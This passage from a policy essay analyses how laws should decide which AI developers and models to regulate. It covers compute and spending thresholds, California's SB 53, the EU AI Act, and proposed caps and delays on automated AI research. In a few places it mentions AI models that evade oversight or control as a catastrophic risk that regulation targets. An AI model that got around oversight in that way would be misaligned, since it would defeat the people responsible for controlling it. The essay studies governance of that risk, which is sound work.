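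Reporting duties show the difference between regulating models and regulating companies. If a law requires a report on every new model, someone has to decide what counts as new, when developers constantly adjust their models, combine them, and put new software around them. Under an entity-based law, the company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new ability it had found in anything it was training, storing or running, and report big decisions in between. Anthropic's Risk Reports already work roughly like this. This approach suits automated research, because a company can speed up its research a great deal by reorganising its work around a model it already has.

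Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on how strict the duties should be. They describe a range that starts with disclosure, passes through independent auditors and a chief risk officer who reports to the board, and ends with the constant inspections that nuclear power plants undergo.

### How training compute loses its grip

Engineers measure training compute in floating-point operations, which are individual calculations. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ of these operations. Bullock and colleagues (2024) explain the measure's advantages in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*. A developer can estimate the number before training starts, and a regulator can check it afterwards. But training compute is a proxy for a model's abilities, which are themselves a proxy for the risk.

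Training compute began to weaken as a proxy for capability in September 2024, when OpenAI introduced o1, a model that reasons before it answers and does better with more time to think. A threshold based on training compute doesn't count the computing power a model uses when it runs. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although Ball and Ramakrishnan think its training compute was almost certainly below the 10²⁶ threshold.

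Better algorithms have a similar effect. Suppose algorithmic efficiency improves 3-fold a year, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three years. For overall progress to double in the same example, automated research would have to raise the improvement to 27-fold a year. Training the model would then take 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations after only one year, so the trigger would go out of date three times as fast at the time when the law mattered most.

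Companies' best models will probably stay above any fixed compute threshold, because training runs keep growing. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this but point out that more and more ordinary models will cross it too, leaving the regulator's few experts less time for each. The May 2024 version of SB 1047 also covered any model expected to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024, so that efficient models would be covered even if they used less compute. The final version dropped that clause and added a requirement that the model had cost more than $100 million to train, which excluded cheaper models.

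Even counting the operations is hard, because a regulator has to decide whether to include the computing that generated synthetic training data, or a training run that crashed and started again. In one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's puzzles, a model above the threshold does automated research and discovers a much better design, which the company uses to train a successor that falls below the threshold. The law could cover the successor because of where its design came from, but then someone would have to judge how much the model and the researchers each contributed to the discovery.

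A law could avoid proxies by naming the dangerous abilities directly, as companies' own capability thresholds do. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that people still disagree about what these abilities are and how to measure them, and that they may emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. If a developer came under the law only by finding a dangerous ability, it would also have a good reason not to look for one. This is a strong argument against using a capability threshold to decide who the law applies to, but it is much weaker when a company must already test its models.

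Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's scheme, many of a covered company's duties would still concern particular models. In a mixed design, training one model above a compute threshold would bring the whole company under the law, and they think this could be a sensible intermediate step. They would also allow a model's clearly dangerous abilities to trigger duties, if legislators wrote the trigger cautiously.

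### Companies on the wrong side of the line

Ball and Ramakrishnan worry most about dangerous models at companies too small for the law to cover. If models well behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons, a $1 billion threshold would not cover most of their developers. They argue that the largest companies would still need special rules, because the newest risks would appear there first, but admit they have no very good answer for everyone else. Strict limits on who may possess a powerful model would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. They therefore recommend spending heavily on making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

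The objection is less serious for automated research than for weapons, since a company with few chips can't speed up its research as much as a company with many, even with the same model. But a spending threshold also goes out of date as research gets cheaper. If the cost of the same research fell by two thirds every year, work that cost $1 billion this year would cost about $330 million next year.

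A spending trigger can also burden a large company whose work is harmless. The sample wording limits this by counting only research on general-purpose AI, so a carmaker that spent $2 billion on self-driving software would be exempt. A company that spent $1 billion on mediocre chatbots would still have the same duties as Anthropic. A report every few months would be a small burden for a company of that size. But nuclear-style inspections would waste a lot of effort for both the company and the inspectors, so spending alone is a poor reason to impose them.

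Companies might also split themselves up to stay under a threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would rarely work, because banking law already treats companies under common control as one, courts can look past a sham subsidiary, and so few companies work at the frontier that everyone would notice the attempt. This seems right for subsidiaries, but whether the law counts spending or revenue matters more. A laboratory that raised $3 billion from investors, spent half of it on research in a year and sold nothing would be well over a $1 billion spending threshold but under any revenue threshold.

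### What existing laws require

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets thresholds for both training compute and revenue. It defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not the compute used to run the model. Most of the demanding duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The legal site Lawfare reports that New York's RAISE Act also exempts companies below $500 million, and that start-ups dispute whether these exemptions spare them the cost of compliance.

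The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose AI to models with "high impact capabilities", regardless of the developer's revenue. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has these capabilities. The European Commission can add other models based on criteria such as benchmark results and the number of users, and it can change the compute threshold as technology develops.

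The duties under these laws have quite different triggers:

| Duty | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| California: publish a safety framework and follow it | The company's revenue and the training compute of at least one model |
| California: send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | The same, normally every three months |
| California: publish a report on a model | Release of a new or substantially modified frontier model |
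| California: tell the state about a critical safety incident | The incident |
| New York: publish a safety framework, test results and reports on models | The company's revenue, together with its development of frontier models |
| EU: assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents | A model's abilities, usually presumed from its training compute |

California's law clearly covers internal deployment, because it requires a large developer to explain in its framework how it manages catastrophic risk from using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. Anthropic's Model 2, which the company kept for its own research, would therefore appear in the summaries to the state if Anthropic had assessed it for such risks. The EU's duties fall on companies that put models on the market, so they may not cover a model that a company uses only for its own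 research. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* describes further uncertainty about the duty to report serious incidents, which depends on how regulators interpret one definition.

Neither California nor the EU requires a company to report how much of its research AI does, or how much faster that research has become. California defines catastrophic risk in terms of weapons, serious crimes committed without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade control, so a company has to discuss automated research only if that research contributes to one of these. In the EU, companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code lists automating AI research among the capabilities a developer should consider when looking for serious risks, but it doesn't call for a measure such as Anthropic's R&D Automation Index.

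California's SB 53 also leaves each company to write its own framework. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate document. A company with two such documents can make demanding promises in the voluntary one and promises that are easier to keep in the one the state can enforce.

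Illinois passed its own law, SB 315, in 2026, bringing the number of states with such laws to three. The federal government had none and, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, opposed state efforts. Nevertheless, the advocacy group ARI reports in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the Trump administration now regularly prevents companies from releasing frontier models, using criteria it hasn't specified. Blocking a release doesn't restrict a model that is already doing research inside the company, and developers can't prepare for a threshold that hasn't been disclosed to them.

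In June 2026 Amodei proposed a stricter federal law in the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Models above a training compute threshold would have to undergo outside testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could then block a model's deployment. A legislative framework that Anthropic published with the essay, under the same title, would also require companies to publish regular risk reports. The proposal would explicitly bring automated research into the law, but training compute would determine which models had to be tested.

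### Limiting the research itself

By September 2026, Amodei had concluded in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that better testing wasn't enough and that companies had to slow down. They would struggle to arrange this among themselves. Lawfare explains that a coordinated pause would be automatically illegal under American antitrust law if a court treated it as an agreement to restrict output. The legal risk depends on the scheme's design. It falls if companies remain free to ignore the scheme, but that also makes the scheme easier to abandon, so most of the detailed proposals rely on the government.

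One approach is to limit the share of computing power that a company uses to make its models more capable. In *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, suggested setting minimum shares for other uses. A company might have to use at least 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for capabilities research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, prefer a direct cap on capabilities research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, and they want governments to use that year to negotiate something more durable.

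In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing for capabilities research, so a 15% cap would cut the computing for that research by about three quarters. But the cap limits the share of computing, not the amount. If the company's total computing tripled every year, its capabilities research would be back to the old amount in about 16 months, though still far below what it could have been without the cap. To hold the amount steady, a regulator would have to keep lowering the percentage.

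To verify the cap, Larsen and Dean would have the company log every job on its chips, including who ran it, the type of chip and how long it took. AI classifiers and human reviewers would then sort the jobs, and the company would publish the totals for an independent auditor to check. Larsen and Dean count a job as capabilities research if it makes models more capable at all, even if it also makes them safer, but they admit that they can't define this category precisely.

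AI Futures Project would avoid some of these arguments by requiring a company to publish nearly all the code and results from its safety allocation. The company would then gain little by hiding capabilities research there, because it would pay for the computing and its competitors would share the benefits. The drawback is that safety researchers might avoid working with the company's best code in case it leaked, which would make their results less useful. AI Futures Project therefore suggests starting with an allocation of about 5% and raising it once the rules seem to work.

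A second approach is to delay a new model's use in research. In his November essay, Amodei proposes such a delay as a speed limit meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models for an initial 60 to 90 days, and an agency could make the wait much longer. AI Futures Project had suggested a delay of about nine months.

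A delay has more effect when progress is fast. If a company's models improve by one unit a month, a three-month delay puts the model doing the research three units behind the newest one. At four units a month, it is 12 units behind. People who doubt that AI research will accelerate should therefore find the rule easy to accept.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait. Lifland expects that keeping this wait in place as progress accelerated would delay the two milestones by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These are medians from very uncertain forecasts.

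The longer estimates also assume that the rule applies to every small improvement, an assumption Lifland calls generous. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might divide one large advance into ten modest ones and use each immediately. This raises the familiar problem of deciding what counts as a new model. An auditor would need to know when each model finished training and which jobs had used it since, and judge whether those jobs were AI research. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to do this, but warns that exemptions for safety research or testing might make the rule easier to game.

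Amodei's remaining proposal would require companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The government could block training and internal use as well as public release, which goes beyond what Amodei had asked for in June. The proposal would turn the if-then promises in companies' own policies into law.

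To verify that a company had met a checkpoint, government agencies or licensed organisations would test its models, and evaluators working inside the company would examine its safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give such evaluators access similar to an employee's. Mowshowitz writes that neither has fully kept this promise, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

| Limit | What an auditor has to check | Likely way around it |
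|---|---|---|
| Cap on capabilities-research computing | Logs of every job on the company's chips | Label the research as something else |
| Waiting period | When a model finished training and what it has done since | Split one advance into small steps |
| Capability checkpoint | Test results and the strength of the safeguards | Argue that the safeguards are good enough |

Lifland prefers compute caps to checkpoints for now. In August, AI Futures Project had said that its best guess at the ideal system was a limit on risk itself, such as less than a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month, because such a limit slows a company down only when that makes people safer. But it also expected companies to pressure the assessors, and feared that a hostile government could use subjective judgements to punish a company it disliked. A compute cap is cruder, but auditors can count chips, so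 a cap is probably the better rule until someone can measure the risk.

American law would make some of these limits hard to impose. According to *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a requirement to get approval before developing dangerous AI would face constraints on how agencies make rules. Classifying dangerous research so that nobody could publish it would be a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it occurs, which courts permit only in narrow circumstances. A cap on chips would probably be easier to defend against a free-speech challenge, because it doesn't stop anyone from publishing.

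### What a company-level rule misses

A rule about a company's research can stop covering a model as soon as someone else gets it. The model that made research 2.5 times as fast at Alder, the imaginary company with plenty of chips, made it only 1.25 times as fast at Birch. If Birch had trained the model, a regulator who looked only at Birch would have seen nothing alarming. Birch could then license the model to a company with as many chips as Alder, and the law might not cover that company until its own spending rose.

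Publishing a model's weights removes even the control that a licence provides. Anyone with enough chips can then use the model for research, and the publisher can't monitor that use or withdraw the model. A law could require tests before publication, but that rule would apply to the model rather than the company.

Compute caps have a related gap. AI Futures Project would ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data, because a company could otherwise pay an outside firm to generate training data and send it back. But some customers do their own AI research. Suppose Alder has to use 70% of its chips to serve customers, and a tenth of that use is AI research. That research takes up 7% of Alder's chips, more than the 5% Alder may use for its own capabilities research. Unless these customers have caps too, the rule would move some of the research to other companies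 instead of slowing it down.

Acceleration can also spread across an industry without any one company reaching a threshold. Twenty developers that each spent $900 million on research would together spend $18 billion, and none would reach a $1 billion threshold. They would also learn from one another and from the leaders. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. The Chinese developers train on the output of American models, copy techniques that have already worked, and sometimes benefit from stolen secrets. A limit on the leading companies would therefore also slow their followers somewhat. Without a limit, any acceleration at the leading companies soon helps developers that the law doesn't cover.

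### Combining the two kinds of trigger

Legislators can join a company trigger and a model trigger with "and" or with "or". SB 53 uses "and" for its strictest duties. The choice matters most for unusual companies:

| Company | Has trained a model above 10²⁶ operations | Spends over $1 billion on AI research | Covered under "and" | Covered under "or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, a large frontier developer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
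| A small company that trained one very large model cheaply | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A large company that runs many small models together | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Birch, when it licenses Alder's model | No | No | No | No |

A rule that applies when either the company or one of its models crosses a threshold suits light duties such as reporting, because they put little burden on a harmless company. A rule that requires both suits expensive duties. Neither rule covers a company like Birch when it only licenses a model, even though it still has to protect the model's weights.

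A more useful combination would use the company trigger to determine which companies have to test models and report on research, and capability thresholds to determine which safeguards they then need. This largely addresses Ball and Ramakrishnan's worry about developers who would rather not test their models, because a large company would have to run the tests whatever it expected to find. It could still run them badly, which is a reason to have outside evaluators.

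For automated research, a model that did well on research tasks would prompt a closer look at the company, whose pace and use of AI agents would then determine whether a cap or a delay applied. Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest something similar in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. The government would define the point at which automated research is likely to pose severe risks, and would give any company that passed it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They aren't sure that slowing down would do more good than harm, so for now they mainly want the government to learn how to measure automated research and prepare to act.

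Anyone who held a dangerous model would have to protect it. Under such a law, Alder would report on the pace of its research and face a cap if it passed the threshold. Birch would not have to report, but it would have to guard its copy of the weights as carefully as Alder does. If Birch bought a hundred thousand chips and used the model for AI research, Alder could be required to tell the regulator, well before the change appeared in Birch's annual spending figures.
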